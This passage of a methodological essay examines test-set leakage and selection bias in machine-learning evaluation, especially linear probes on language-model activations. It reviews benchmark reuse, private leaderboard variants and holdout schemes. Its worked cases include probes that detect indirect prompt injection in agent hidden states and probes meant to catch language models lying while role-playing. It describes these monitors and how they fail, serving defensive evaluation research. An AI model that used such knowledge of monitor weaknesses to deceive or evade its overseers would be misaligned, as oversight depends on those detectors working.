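When there was no gap, nearly always both rules had picked the same version. The gaps were small, but they were about ten times as large on the two benchmarks with around 4,000 examples as on CIFAR-10. When Fregonara and colleagues scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on an independent set of 2,000 images, the advantage of tuning on the test set disappeared, as expected if that advantage was only selection bias.

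They conclude that tuning on the test set is relatively benign, mainly because rankings hardly change when every model is tuned in the same way, and they encourage researchers to report it openly. The eight networks ranked in the same order under both rules on CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, and only one neighbouring pair swapped places on MRPC.

This doesn't help a reader who compares papers that followed different rules. When tuned on validation data, the two best networks on MRPC were DeBERTa at 86.2% and RoBERTa at 86.0%. RoBERTa tuned on the test set scored 87.1%, which would put it in first place. Fregonara and colleagues accept that this comparison favours the model tuned on test data, and note that the gap is usually smaller than the variation from run to run. However, averaging over more runs reduces that variation and leaves the bias unchanged.

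Their search covered only 30 random configurations. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, analysed searches over 500 configurations on ten datasets and compared the winner's validation score with its score on 5,000 separate test rows. The case closest to a probe is a penalised linear classifier with 500 rows, a fifth of them held out for validation. For that case, they estimate from a statistical model that the winner's validation accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by 0.030 on average. If every configuration had a true accuracy of 0.80 and the noise in the 500 scores were independent, the excess would be about 0.12, so the scores were probably highly correlated. The data came from other researchers' experiments, in which the winner was refitted on all 500 rows before testing. Refitting on more rows tends to improve a model, so the real excess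 may be slightly above 0.030.

Across all algorithms and metrics in the analysis, replacing the single validation split with five-fold cross-validation reduced the excess by 0.020 on average. Using 5,000 rows instead of 500 reduced it by 0.026. Measuring AUROC instead of accuracy increased it by 0.021, which matters because many probe studies select by AUROC.

Schneider and colleagues mainly studied whether long searches make the chosen model itself worse. They reanalysed seven earlier studies, leaving out runs in which tuning hardly improved the test score. In about 10% of the remaining runs, the configuration with the best validation score did worse on test data than the first one tried.

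### Test sets reused by a whole field

Thousands of researchers tune their models to the same test set on a popular benchmark, so the search for a high score is much longer. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether this had inflated scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks then almost ten years old. They built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using new images from the original sources and the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

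Roth cites the ImageNet drop as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the original scores. Recht and colleagues drew a different conclusion from their own data. They divide the drop into overfitting to the old test set, a difference in distribution between the old and new images, and sampling error. Sampling error is at most about one point with 10,000 images, which is too small to explain the drop. They compared models from different years to distinguish the other two.

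If reuse were the main cause, later models should have lost more, because their designers had more past results on the test set to learn from. They would have gained accuracy on the old images and little on the new ones. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. On CIFAR-10, the relation was approximately

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7,

with both accuracies in per cent. Each point gained on the old test set was therefore worth about 1.7 points on the new one. On ImageNet it was worth 1.1. The ranking of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, an early neural network, lost 12.5 points on ImageNet, while the most accurate model in the study lost 10.7.

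"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" found that accuracy depends heavily on how the test images are selected. Paid workers marked which candidate images matched a label, and the researchers built three new test sets that differed in how often workers had selected the images. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set for the set with the least frequently selected images, and 2.1 points higher for the set with the most frequently selected. The choice of images therefore changed average accuracy by 13.9 points, more than the 11.8-point drop itself. This doesn't prove that image selection caused the drop, because the set with the 11.8-point drop was also the closest to the original in selection frequency.

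Overall, the evidence is against Roth's reading. But as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, reuse could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which a comparison between models would not reveal. Testing for this would require new data from exactly the same distribution as the old test set.

In competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, participants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard, while the organisers keep a second test set that they use only once, for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two sets of results in more than 100 competitions (112, according to a NeurIPS review of the paper) and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". As *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out, the second test set had the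 same distribution as the first, so this study avoids the main difficulty with the rebuilt image benchmarks.

The result contradicted an earlier claim in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) that comparing the two Kaggle scores frequently reveals significant overfitting. The paper cited discussions on Kaggle's blog and forums. Individual cases like these can occur even if the effect is small overall, and people are more likely to discuss a competition in which the leaders fell sharply.

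### Why these results don't clear small test sets

Reuse has done so little damage partly because the test sets are large. On 10,000 images, the measured accuracy of a classifier that is right 95% of the time has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. The best of 1,000 such classifiers with independent noise would therefore score only about 0.7 points too high. On a test split of 200 prompts, it would score about five points too high.

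Popular models also make similar mistakes, which reduces the bias just as correlated scores do for probes on neighbouring layers. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites work showing that a reused test set is also substantially harder to overfit when there are many classes, and ImageNet has 1,000. A typical probe study has two classes and a few hundred test rows, so the similarity between candidates is the only one of these protections it has.

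### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Large language models brought a new form of selection to public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses a statistical method to turn the votes into a score for each language model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found the site had allowed a few companies to test several variants in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4.

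If all 27 variants were equally good and had independent noise, the best score would be about two standard errors too high. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

Part of such a gain can be real, since people may prefer one variant's replies, but measuring that part would require votes collected after the variant was chosen. Even those votes would not apply to the product if the company released a different model, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to customers.

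The team discloses that several members worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a provider can test at once, for example to three. Publishing all the scores wouldn't remove the bias from the best one, but readers could see how many scores it was chosen from.

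### Holdouts designed for reuse

A researcher who sees each score before designing the next model can overfit much faster than one who picks the best of a fixed list. Suppose a researcher generates 100 sets of random yes-or-no predictions for a test split of 200 prompts, half of them positive. The best set will be right on about 59% of the prompts. If the researcher instead reverses every set that scores below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 100, the vote will be right on about 71%, although its accuracy on new prompts is still 50%. On 10,000 test prompts, the same method reaches only about 53%. *The Benchmark Lottery* credits this type of attack to Blum and Hardt and gives the general rule that the possible inflation grows in proportion to √(i/N), where i is the number of submissions and N is the number of test rows.

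Two methods proposed in 2015 limit how much each score reveals about the test set. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) describes one as adding noise and the other as limiting feedback, and notes that most people still use an ordinary holdout.

The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues gives the researcher access to the held-out rows only through a program. The researcher submits a classifier, and the program computes its accuracy on both the training rows and the held-out rows. If the two differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, the program returns the training accuracy, so the researcher learns almost nothing about the held-out rows. Otherwise, it returns the held-out accuracy with some noise added. After it has done this a fixed number of times, it stops answering.

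Until then, every answer is close to the true accuracy with high probability, even if each classifier depends on all the earlier answers. The number of submissions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out rows. However, the answers are noisier, and the method needs far more data, with thousands of rows required for useful precision. It also helps little when classifiers fit their training rows perfectly. The lightly penalised probe in the running example has a training accuracy of 100% and a true accuracy of perhaps 80%, so every submission would use up some of the budget.

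The second method, Blum and Hardt's Ladder, is simpler and was designed for competitions. It stores the best score so far and a minimum step. When a new submission beats the stored score by more than the step, the Ladder rounds the new score to a multiple of the step, stores it and shows it. Otherwise it shows the stored score again. With a step of 0.04, a participant whose stored score is 0.80 would still see 0.80 after a submission that scores 0.83, but would see 0.84 after one that scores 0.85.

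This defeats the majority-vote attack because nearly all the random submissions get the same reply, so the attacker can't tell which ones to reverse. More generally, the best score can rise only a limited number of times, at most 25 with a step of 0.04, which limits how much information about the test labels can leak. Recht and colleagues suggest that research communities may unintentionally follow a similar rule, which might help explain why they found so little overfitting.

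The Ladder guarantees only that the displayed score stays close to the true performance of the best submission so far. It provides no estimate for the others, and it hides improvements smaller than the step. With k submissions and n test rows, the error in the displayed score is at most of the order of

(ln(kn)/n)^(1/3).

This bound shrinks more slowly than the 1/√n of an untouched test set. Ignoring constant factors, it is about 0.11 for 32 submissions with 10,000 rows and 0.35 with 200 rows. The guarantee is therefore useless in practice for a test split of 200 prompts.

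## Where the two errors arise in probe studies

A probe study usually has far fewer test rows than the large image benchmarks, and a researcher can compare hundreds of candidates in an afternoon. Test rows can influence the result at almost every step, and published studies contain examples for most of these steps.

### Why probes are exposed

Running prompts through a language model is slow, but researchers do it once and store the activations. Fitting another probe then takes almost no compute. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports a fitting time of under a millisecond for a difference-of-means direction. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) reports about ten minutes of GPU time to extract activations from six models, and several hours on CPUs for all the probing.

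Probes take little compute to refit, which encourages long searches. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* describes a sweep over layers, four ways of pooling the tokens and three penalty strengths. If the sweep covered all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five models in the study, it compared 384 candidates for that model alone.

Probe studies have far fewer labelled rows than candidates. The code-security study had 152 held-out functions. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) used 400 items per dataset, 80 of which were test rows.

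Features also outnumber rows, which can make identical classes look well separated. Hai and Li simulated 300 rows with 768 features and no true difference between the classes, then estimated the distance s between the class means, in units of the spread within each class. The usual estimate was 3.24, although the true value was 0. In their model, the best possible AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so an estimate of 3.24 implies an AUROC of 0.99. The usual estimate multiplies the observed difference in means by itself, so chance differences in all 768 features add up. When Hai and Li instead multiplied the difference from one half of the data by the difference from the other half, most of the chance differences cancelled and the estimate fell to 0.50.

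### The points where test rows can enter

A typical study splits the prompts, stores and scales their activations, fits many probes and reports the best one.

| Step | How test rows can enter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the prompts | Two versions of one prompt fall on opposite sides | The probe is scored on near-copies of training rows |
| Scaling the stored activations | The researcher fits one scaler to all rows | Pooled statistics |
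| Sweeping layers, penalties and seeds | The researcher compares candidates by test score | Selection bias |
| Choosing the token position and pooling | The researcher tries another option after a disappointing test score | Selection bias from candidates that nobody counted |
| Setting the threshold or the sign | The researcher keeps whichever works best on the test rows | Inflated accuracy, and for the sign also inflated AUROC |
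| Naming the best layer | The researcher reads the peak off a plot of test scores | Selection bias and an unreliable claim about depth |

Pooled scaling is an easy mistake when the stored activations form one array with a row for every prompt. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, avoid this by computing z-scores with statistics from the training split. Hai and Li describe five-fold cross-validation on standardised features but do not specify in their protocol whether the means and standard deviations come from the training folds.

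A threshold can depend on test rows even when nobody tunes it for accuracy. Llorente-Saguer reports the share of harmful prompts that a probe catches when it wrongly flags 1% of benign ones, using a threshold taken from the evaluation data. That data includes 750 benign prompts, so the threshold depends on the seven or eight with the highest scores. The result fairly describes how the probe ranks these prompts, but a deployed probe needs a threshold before the traffic arrives, and its false-positive rate will then differ from 1%. The estimates are also noisy. One probe caught 66% of harmful prompts, with a 95% interval from 50% to 76%.

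Choosing the sign of a direction is an easily overlooked source of leakage. For directions fitted without labels, Llorente-Saguer reverses the scores whenever the AUROC on the evaluation set is below 0.5. Contrast-consistent search was evaluated in much the same way, using accuracy. With this rule, a random direction had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.74 on the 12 models. Llorente-Saguer discloses the rule and applies it only to the baselines, so the rule makes the comparison harder for the supervised probes.

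### Layers chosen by their test scores

Indirect prompt injection hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email or web page. Dong and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the latest material an agent received contains such an attack. They trained on eight of 92 combinations of task suite, attack and agent instruction. Their strictest held-out set has 16 combinations whose task suite, attack and instruction are all absent from training. For each of eight language models, they report the layer with the highest AUROC on this set, with scores from 0.934 to 0.979. They state that they selected the layer "descriptively" by this score.

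Sampling noise probably explains little of these results. The strict set for GLM-5.2, one of the larger models, has 22,691 scored points, but they come from only 16 combinations, so they are not independent. Even if a correlation of 0.01 within combinations made them equivalent to about 1,500 independent points, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.95 would be about 0.008.

Real differences between layers are harder to dismiss. The best layer was layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, 18 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B and 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. Dong and colleagues note that the signal usually extends over several neighbouring layers, so missing the peak by a layer or two should lower the score only slightly. However, the position of the peak in one model did not predict its position in another, so a developer who had only the training attacks might choose a layer that transfers less well to new ones. The strict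 set is meant to measure this loss, and choosing the layer on that set leaves part of the loss out of the result. The scores are therefore good evidence that some layer contains a signal that transfers, but they may overstate how well a probe would transfer if its developer had never seen the new attacks.

The same paper's later experiments use the selected layers by default, including on data that had no part in the selection. On 15,147 points from two other benchmarks, the Qwen3-8B probe reached an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.975 on the strict set for a probe trained on the English data. The two sets differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure selection bias. But a score of 0.965 makes it unlikely that the choice of layer produced the main finding.

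Aiersilan's study of hallucination covers three language models and four datasets, with 70% of each dataset for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Aiersilan fitted probes at every layer with three seeds, scored them on the test split, and defined the best layer as the one with the highest average AUROC. The paper gives no use for the 40 validation rows, so Aiersilan appears to have used the test rows to choose the layer. The resulting AUROCs for linear probes range from 0.904 to 1.000.

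With 80 test rows, an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.034. If all 33 layers of a model were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the best one would score about 0.03 too high. The true excess may be smaller, because Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower the AUROC by at most 0.02. That estimate is slightly optimistic, since the choice of fixed layers was based on the same results. Both figures are far below the gap of at least 0.367 between the probes and the detectors that sample several answers from the model, so a correction would not change the outcome of the main comparison. It could more easily change the outcome of the paper's comparison of linear probes with small neural networks, where none of the differences exceeds 0.010.

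The baselines in that study also seem to have benefited from test rows. The probes use a fixed threshold of 0.5, while each baseline uses the threshold that maximises the sum of its true-positive and true-negative rates. The paper does not say which rows were used to set these thresholds. However, every published baseline accuracy is a multiple of 1/400 after rounding, and many are impossible on 80 rows. The baselines were therefore probably scored on all 400 items, which left no separate rows for setting the thresholds. Setting them on the scored rows would explain how a detector with a worse-than-chance AUROC of 0.433 could have an accuracy of 52.8%. The probes outperformed the baselines despite this advantage, which strengthens the case for the probes.

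### Cross-validated and held-out scores after a sweep

The code-security study selected probes on one set of rows and reported results on another. The probes had to distinguish vulnerable Python functions from their repaired versions. For each language model, the study kept the configuration with the highest AUROC in five-fold cross-validation, then scored the selected probe on the 152 held-out functions. Both the folds and the final split kept all code from the same project together.

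| Model | Cross-validated AUROC of the winner | Held-out AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.841 | 0.846 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.838 | 0.821 | −0.017 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.831 | 0.844 | +0.013 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.846 | 0.771 | −0.075 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.846 | 0.787 | −0.059 |

The held-out score is 0.027 lower on average, as selection bias would lead us to expect. But a held-out AUROC of about 0.8 on 152 functions has a standard error of roughly 0.035, and all five models share the same functions, so an unusually hard set would lower several scores together. Differences between the projects on each side could also contribute. The table is therefore consistent with selection bias, but we can't determine the size of the bias from it.

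Devstral and Llama have the two highest cross-validated scores but the two lowest held-out scores. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* reports the held-out scores as its results on this dataset, so its claims don't depend on the cross-validated scores used for selection.

### What a flat layer profile excuses

A common reply is that the choice of layer hardly matters, because many layers give nearly the same result. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Llorente-Saguer, who fitted directions for harmful intent in 12 small language models from four families, using 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. Llorente-Saguer then chose the layer using a separate validation set of 50 harmful and 50 benign prompts, and evaluated the directions on a third set.

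In the Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families, the AUROC was above 0.92 from the early layers onward. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the selected layer "is not load-bearing for the headline metrics" in these families. But in Qwen2.5, the AUROC was below 0.80 from layer 2 to layer 20 of 24. Selection on the validation set gave layer 22, where the difference-of-means probe for the instruction-tuned version reached 0.975. A researcher who picked a middle layer by habit would have concluded that this model represents harmful intent poorly.

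A flat profile limits how much a researcher can gain by choosing the layer on test data. The test score of a layer fixed in advance is an unbiased estimate of that layer's performance, and the best layer's test score can exceed it by at most the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the profile. The choice can add at most 0.01 if all layers score between 0.97 and 0.98, but up to 0.07 if scores range from 0.92 to 0.99.

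The limit applies only to the plotted metric. Averaged over the 12 models, two of Llorente-Saguer's fitting methods had AUROCs of 0.975 and 0.982, but they caught 71% and 80% of harmful prompts, respectively, at a 1% false-positive rate. These are fitting methods, not layers, but they show that candidates with nearly equal AUROCs can differ a lot at the false-positive rates where a deployed detector would operate. A flat AUROC profile therefore doesn't justify choosing the layer on test data and then reporting the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

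The profile also depends on how the researcher extracts the activations. The dip in Qwen2.5 appeared when Llorente-Saguer took the maximum of each feature over the tokens of the raw prompt. When the prompt was in its chat format and the activations came from the last token only, the instruction-tuned version had an AUROC of 0.990 at layer 12, in the middle of the dip. A researcher who varies both the layer and the token position is searching a grid, and a flat profile across layers at one token position gives no information about the profiles at other positions.

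When probe scores are nearly the same across layers, noise determines which layer scores highest, so the peak doesn't support a claim about the best layer. On Aiersilan's synthetic dataset, several late layers reached an AUROC of 1.000, and Aiersilan calls the location of the maximum arbitrary.

High scores at every layer can be a sign of a flaw in the data. Llorente-Saguer noticed that every prompt from the main harmful dataset ended in a full stop, whereas almost none from the benign one had any final punctuation. A classifier that used only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99 until Llorente-Saguer removed that punctuation. A probe could have detected a full stop at many layers, so the uncorrected data might have produced similarly high scores across layers that had nothing to do with harm.

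### Related rows on opposite sides of the split

Probe datasets often contain pairs that differ in one respect, such as a true and a false answer to the same question. Pairs help to isolate the property of interest, but if the researcher assigns rows to splits one at a time, one member of a pair can end up in the training set and the other in the test set. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) documents a case in which this leak made the score worse.

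Yen trained probes on 852 rows from the NQ-Swap dataset to classify whether a passage agrees with or contradicts what the language model learned in training. Each example appears in both versions. When Yen split the rows at random, held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When Yen kept both versions of each example on the same side of the split, accuracy was 0.56.

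A simple model explains how this can happen. Let the two versions of example i have the activations

c_i + d and c_i − d,

where c_i is the content they share and d is the effect of the contradiction. Suppose that the version with the contradiction is in the training split and its twin is in the test split. The probe has more features than training rows, so it can fit the training version by giving a positive score to its content, c_i. The test twin then has the score w·c_i − w·d, where w is the vector of weights. If the contradiction has only a weak effect at this layer, w·c_i is the larger term. The twin gets a positive score, which is wrong.

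This can't happen in the same way when both versions are in the training split. They share c_i but have opposite labels, so the probe can separate them only through d. Keeping pairs together therefore removes the leak from the score and also forces the probe to learn the intended difference.

The leak does little harm in layers where d is strong enough to outweigh the shared content, but it can push accuracy below chance in layers where d is weak. It therefore changes the gaps between layers as well as their average accuracy, so ranking layers by held-out accuracy is no longer reliable. A researcher who sees an accuracy of 0.244 can at least tell that something is wrong, but a leak that lowered a score from 0.85 to 0.75 would probably go unnoticed.

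Related rows with the same label usually inflate the test score when the split separates them. If one paraphrase of a harmful request is in the training set and another is in the test set, a probe can label the test version correctly from its topic. Dong and colleagues ran each attack three times and scored several moments in each run, which produced many related rows. They split the data by combination of task suite, attack and instruction, so these rows all stay on the same side of the split.

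Both effects could occur in Aiersilan's datasets. Most of them pair a true and a false answer to the same prompt, and the paper describes a split balanced by class but doesn't mention keeping pairs together. Under a random split, about 70% of test rows would have their partner in the training set. The description of the synthetic dataset also lists only 78 facts, such as national capitals and chemical symbols, with one true and one false item for each. That makes 156 items, but the dataset has 400, so some facts must appear several times. Unless the split kept all items about a fact on the same side, the AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000 on this dataset are weak evidence that the probes work on new facts.

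Researchers can measure this leak by scoring the same data under both grouped and random splits. Hai and Li do this in their study of social bias. Their sentences come in pairs, such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", built from 340 contexts. Their grouped folds keep each pair together and never put the same context in both training and test data. Where every sentence mentions a demographic group, the grouped AUROC is already close to 1, so a leak could barely raise it. The comparison is more informative for datasets that also include neutral sentences.

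Repeating cross-validation with different seeds doesn't add new rows of data. Hai and Li averaged their results over five seeds, each of which split the same sample again. An earlier version of their significance test treated the five results as independent, and its false positive rate on pure noise was 22% to 37% instead of the intended 5%.

### When ordinary validation picks a poor layer

Keeping related rows in the same split prevents leakage between them from inflating the validation score, but the layer selected by that score may still not be useful. Yen's probe was mainly meant to detect a different kind of conflict. Yen gave a language model biographies with an altered year and asked it to split them into separate claims. The probe had to distinguish claims in which the model restored the true year from those in which it copied the altered one.

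Under the leaky split, held-out accuracy and a second selection rule both chose layer 20. On the new task, which used altered biographies, the AUROC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28. Average accuracy on the corrected split was also higher at layer 20 (0.88) than at layer 28 (0.82), so the leak does not explain why layer 28 was missed. The validation data came from NQ-Swap, and the best layer for NQ-Swap was not the best layer for the altered biographies.

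Choosing layer 28 because of its AUROC of 0.98 would mean selecting on the test data. The new task had only 170 claims, and Yen found that random directions could separate them surprisingly well. At layer 28, the middle 95% of random directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91. After a correction for testing 21 layers, the probe did significantly better than random directions only at layer 28, and only under two of three ways of drawing them. Yen reports the results for every layer tested and does not treat the peak as proof that the two conflicts share a mechanism.

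A harder version of the same problem arises in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026). They tested existing probes on answers from language models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. For each probe, they held back part of its training data for validation and chose the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC. For most probes this gave a layer near the middle of the model, but for two it would have given layers 4 and 5.

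The training data probably explain why the rule selects an early layer. One of the two probes is trained on scientific facts that follow an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The other is trained on the answers "Yes" and "No" to the single question "Are you being deceptive?". A probe on an early layer can separate these cases by their wording alone. It can do the same on validation rows of the same kind, so early layers tie with later ones and the rule picks the earliest. The validation score would then be correct for those rows but a poor guide to how well the probe detects lies.

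Von Klinski and colleagues instead chose layers 22 and 36 for these two probes, based on the probes' performance on a separate dataset in which models play characters with a reason to deceive. They disclose the change, describe it as an advantage for the two probes, and note that the probes' original developers selected layers in a similar way. They report results for the earlier layers in an appendix.

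There is no sign that the role-play data share rows with the evaluation. Other researchers published the role-play dataset in 2023, whereas von Klinski and colleagues built the evaluation from new questions, 15 new characters and newly generated answers. The two datasets overlap in the type of task, since both involve a model playing a part. The role-play data therefore serve as validation data that are closer to the intended use than the training data are. Using them to choose a layer is legitimate, but it gives the two probes information that the others didn't get, so the comparison is not quite even.

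The advantage did not make either probe reliable. With Llama 3.3 70B, the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions had an AUROC of 0.862 when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters. When both kinds of answer followed the same character description, the AUROC fell to 0.438. The probe based on the single question scored 0.196 in the first comparison and 0.655 in the second. Its developers had reversed its direction because of their own test results, and the score of 0.196 suggests that the reversal did not carry over to the new data.

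Test information can also leak, less visibly, through the design of the new probe in the same paper. Von Klinski and colleagues found that older probes often responded to whether an answer followed instructions instead of whether it was true. They then used these findings to build training data in which the true answers were not always the ones that followed instructions, and the resulting probe scored 0.980 and 0.976 in the two conditions. They did not fit the probe on the evaluation rows, but earlier results on those rows influenced what they put into the training data. The probe also scored at least 0.900 in both conditions on two Gemma models. This is evidence that the design works on other models, but the questions and characters were the same, so it doesn't test the design on new questions or characters.

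## A correct protocol for training, validation and test data

Researchers can prevent most of these leaks by setting the test rows aside until they have fitted the scaler, chosen the layer and threshold, and made every other choice. Test rows can't influence choices that researchers made before using those rows.

### The procedure

Suppose that the researcher in the running example tries five penalty strengths on each of the 32 layers, which makes 160 candidates.

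1. Write down the claim and the unit that will be new in deployment. The unit may be a prompt, a story, a code project, a type of attack or a language model.
2. Split the data by that unit before computing anything from them, so that rows from one unit never fall in two splits.
3. For each layer, compute the means and standard deviations from the 600 training rows and store them.
4. Scale the training rows with the stored numbers and fit all 160 candidates to them.
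5. Scale the 200 validation rows with the same stored numbers. Use their scores to choose the layer, penalty and stopping point, and then to set the threshold of the chosen probe.
6. Freeze the whole pipeline, from the prompt template to the threshold.
7. Run it on the 200 test rows once and report the result, whatever it is.

In pseudocode:

```
train, val, test = split_by_unit(prompts, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2)

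for layer in layers:
    scaler = fit_scaler(train.x[layer])
    for penalty in penalties:
        probe = fit_probe(scaler(train.x[layer]), train.y, penalty)
        val_score = auroc(probe(scaler(val.x[layer])), val.y)
        keep(layer, penalty, scaler, probe, val_score)

best = candidate with the highest val_score
threshold = choose_threshold(best, val)
save(best, threshold)

report(evaluate(best, threshold, test))   # first and only use of test
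```

The unit chosen in the first step determines which claims the test score can support. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, trained probes to detect answers that the supplied documents don't support. The probes read the activations of a separate "observer" model, so in principle they work on answers from any language model. To test this, the team refitted the probes without one model's answers. But their dataset pairs each of 2,514 contexts with answers from six models, so the excluded model's test prompts were still in the training data, attached to the other five models' answers. A claim about new models answering new prompts needs a split by context as well. The team ran both versions, and excluding a model changed the AUROC by +0.002 to +0.004 on average under the first split and by −0.003 under the second, so the choice of split made little difference in this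 case.

The frozen pipeline has to include details that seem unrelated to statistics, such as numeric precision. Rathmayr and colleagues sometimes accidentally extracted activations in a different precision from the one used for fitting, and the AUROC dropped by 0.02 to 0.16. The token position, the layer and the rule for truncating long inputs belong in the saved file for the same reason.

Scoring the test rows once means evaluating one frozen pipeline on them, and that evaluation can report several metrics, such as accuracy, AUROC and false-positive rate. Rerunning the same pipeline after a crash is harmless, but changing the probe because of a disappointing test score turns the test split into a validation split. A researcher who expects to need repeated access to the test data should plan for it from the start, for example by using a reusable holdout.

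### A published example

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, followed this order closely. They asked whether a language model's activations contain information about what will happen later in a story it is writing. Four models wrote 500 stories each. Another language model marked the main events and labelled each by whether the change was within a character, between characters or in the story world. Probes then predicted the labels of later events from the activations at the end of an earlier one.

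For each model, Jung and colleagues used 300 stories for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing, and kept all events from a story in the same split. They standardised every feature with the mean and standard deviation of the training rows and applied the same values to the other two splits. To avoid dividing by zero, they gave a scale of one to any feature that never varied in training. They chose among five penalty strengths by validation score, and then fixed one layer per model by its average validation score. For a model with 64 layers, this is a search over 320 candidates for every prediction target. They also specified that ties go to the stronger penalty and the earlier layer.

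The measure was average precision, a ranking score whose chance level equals the share of positives. When predicting the next event, the probes scored 0.643 to 0.754 on the test stories, where chance was 0.430 to 0.473. The competing predictors, which used only the text, had the same splits and penalty search as the probes, so neither benefited from extra tuning.

A later experiment in the same paper did not fully separate pilot data from test data. Jung and colleagues added a probe's direction to a model's activations while it wrote a story, to see whether this would change the story's events. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, one model responded as intended and another did not, so they continued with the first. The main experiment used 100 random seeds, including all 30 from the pilot, so almost a third of the final sample had already been used to choose the model. They disclose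 the overlap and say that the larger experiment is not an independent replication. Reporting the other 70 seeds separately would have removed the problem.

### The scaler as part of the detector

As the earlier algebra for linear probes showed, a researcher can merge the stored scaler into the probe's weights and constant. Rathmayr and colleagues do this for a pipeline with three steps. They standardise the activations h with the training means μ and standard deviations τ, project the result onto 512 principal components with a matrix W, and apply logistic regression with weights w and constant b. Before the squeezing function, the score is

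w · Wᵀ[(h − μ)/τ] + b = v · h + c,

with v_j = (Ww)_j / τ_j and c = b − v · μ.

They give the formula for the weights, and the formula for the constant follows from the same substitution. The deployed detector computes one dot product, which takes less than half a millisecond. The projection is still useful during fitting because it reduces the number of parameters to estimate from several thousand to 513.

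Nobody should recompute the scaler later, because doing so changes the detector even if the weights file stays the same. Suppose a detector has one feature, with w = 2 and b = −0.5, and the training rows have mean 10 and standard deviation 4. Folding the scaler into the weights gives v = w/4 = 0.5 and c = b − 10v = −5.5, and an input of 14 scores 1.5 with either formula. If somebody refits the scaler on new data and gets a mean of 11 with the same standard deviation, c becomes −6 and the same input scores 1.0. The test score then describes only the old detector.

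Merging the steps also provides a check, because the merged probe and the original pipeline, run on the same few rows, should give the same scores up to rounding. A larger difference means that some part of the code is using different statistics.

### Refitting on training and validation data

After choosing a configuration, many researchers refit it on the training and validation rows together, because 800 rows usually give a better probe than 600. This is legitimate as long as the test rows are excluded. Refitting can change the weights, the constant and the scaler, but the layer, token position, penalty and number of training passes stay as chosen, because no validation rows are left for choosing them again.

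Some software sums the loss over all rows before adding the penalty. With 800 rows instead of 600, the same penalty setting gives the penalty a quarter less weight relative to the data. Jung and colleagues avoid this by averaging the loss, with equal weight for every story.

The old threshold no longer applies, because refitting changes the scale of the scores. We can't set a new one directly on the validation rows, because the refitted probe has trained on them. If it separates the classes perfectly, every threshold in the gap between them gives 100% accuracy. One solution is to run five-fold cross-validation on the 800 rows with the chosen settings, score each row with the probe that did not train on it, and set the threshold on those scores. This is approximate, because each of these probes trained on 640 rows. Holding some rows back just for the threshold is simpler if there are enough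 of them. Jung and colleagues didn't refit at all, so their validation scores came from the same probe they kept.

The researcher should choose one version before testing and score only that one on the test rows. Scoring both and keeping the better one would use the test rows for selection. A final refit on all 1,000 rows before deployment may well improve the probe, but the published score applies only to the earlier probe, and no untouched rows are left to check the new one.

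### Nested cross-validation for small sets

With only 100 labelled rows, a test split of 20 is too small to be useful, because at a true accuracy of 0.85 the 95% interval for accuracy would be about ±0.16. Nested cross-validation tests every row once, without using that row in any choice that affects its own score.

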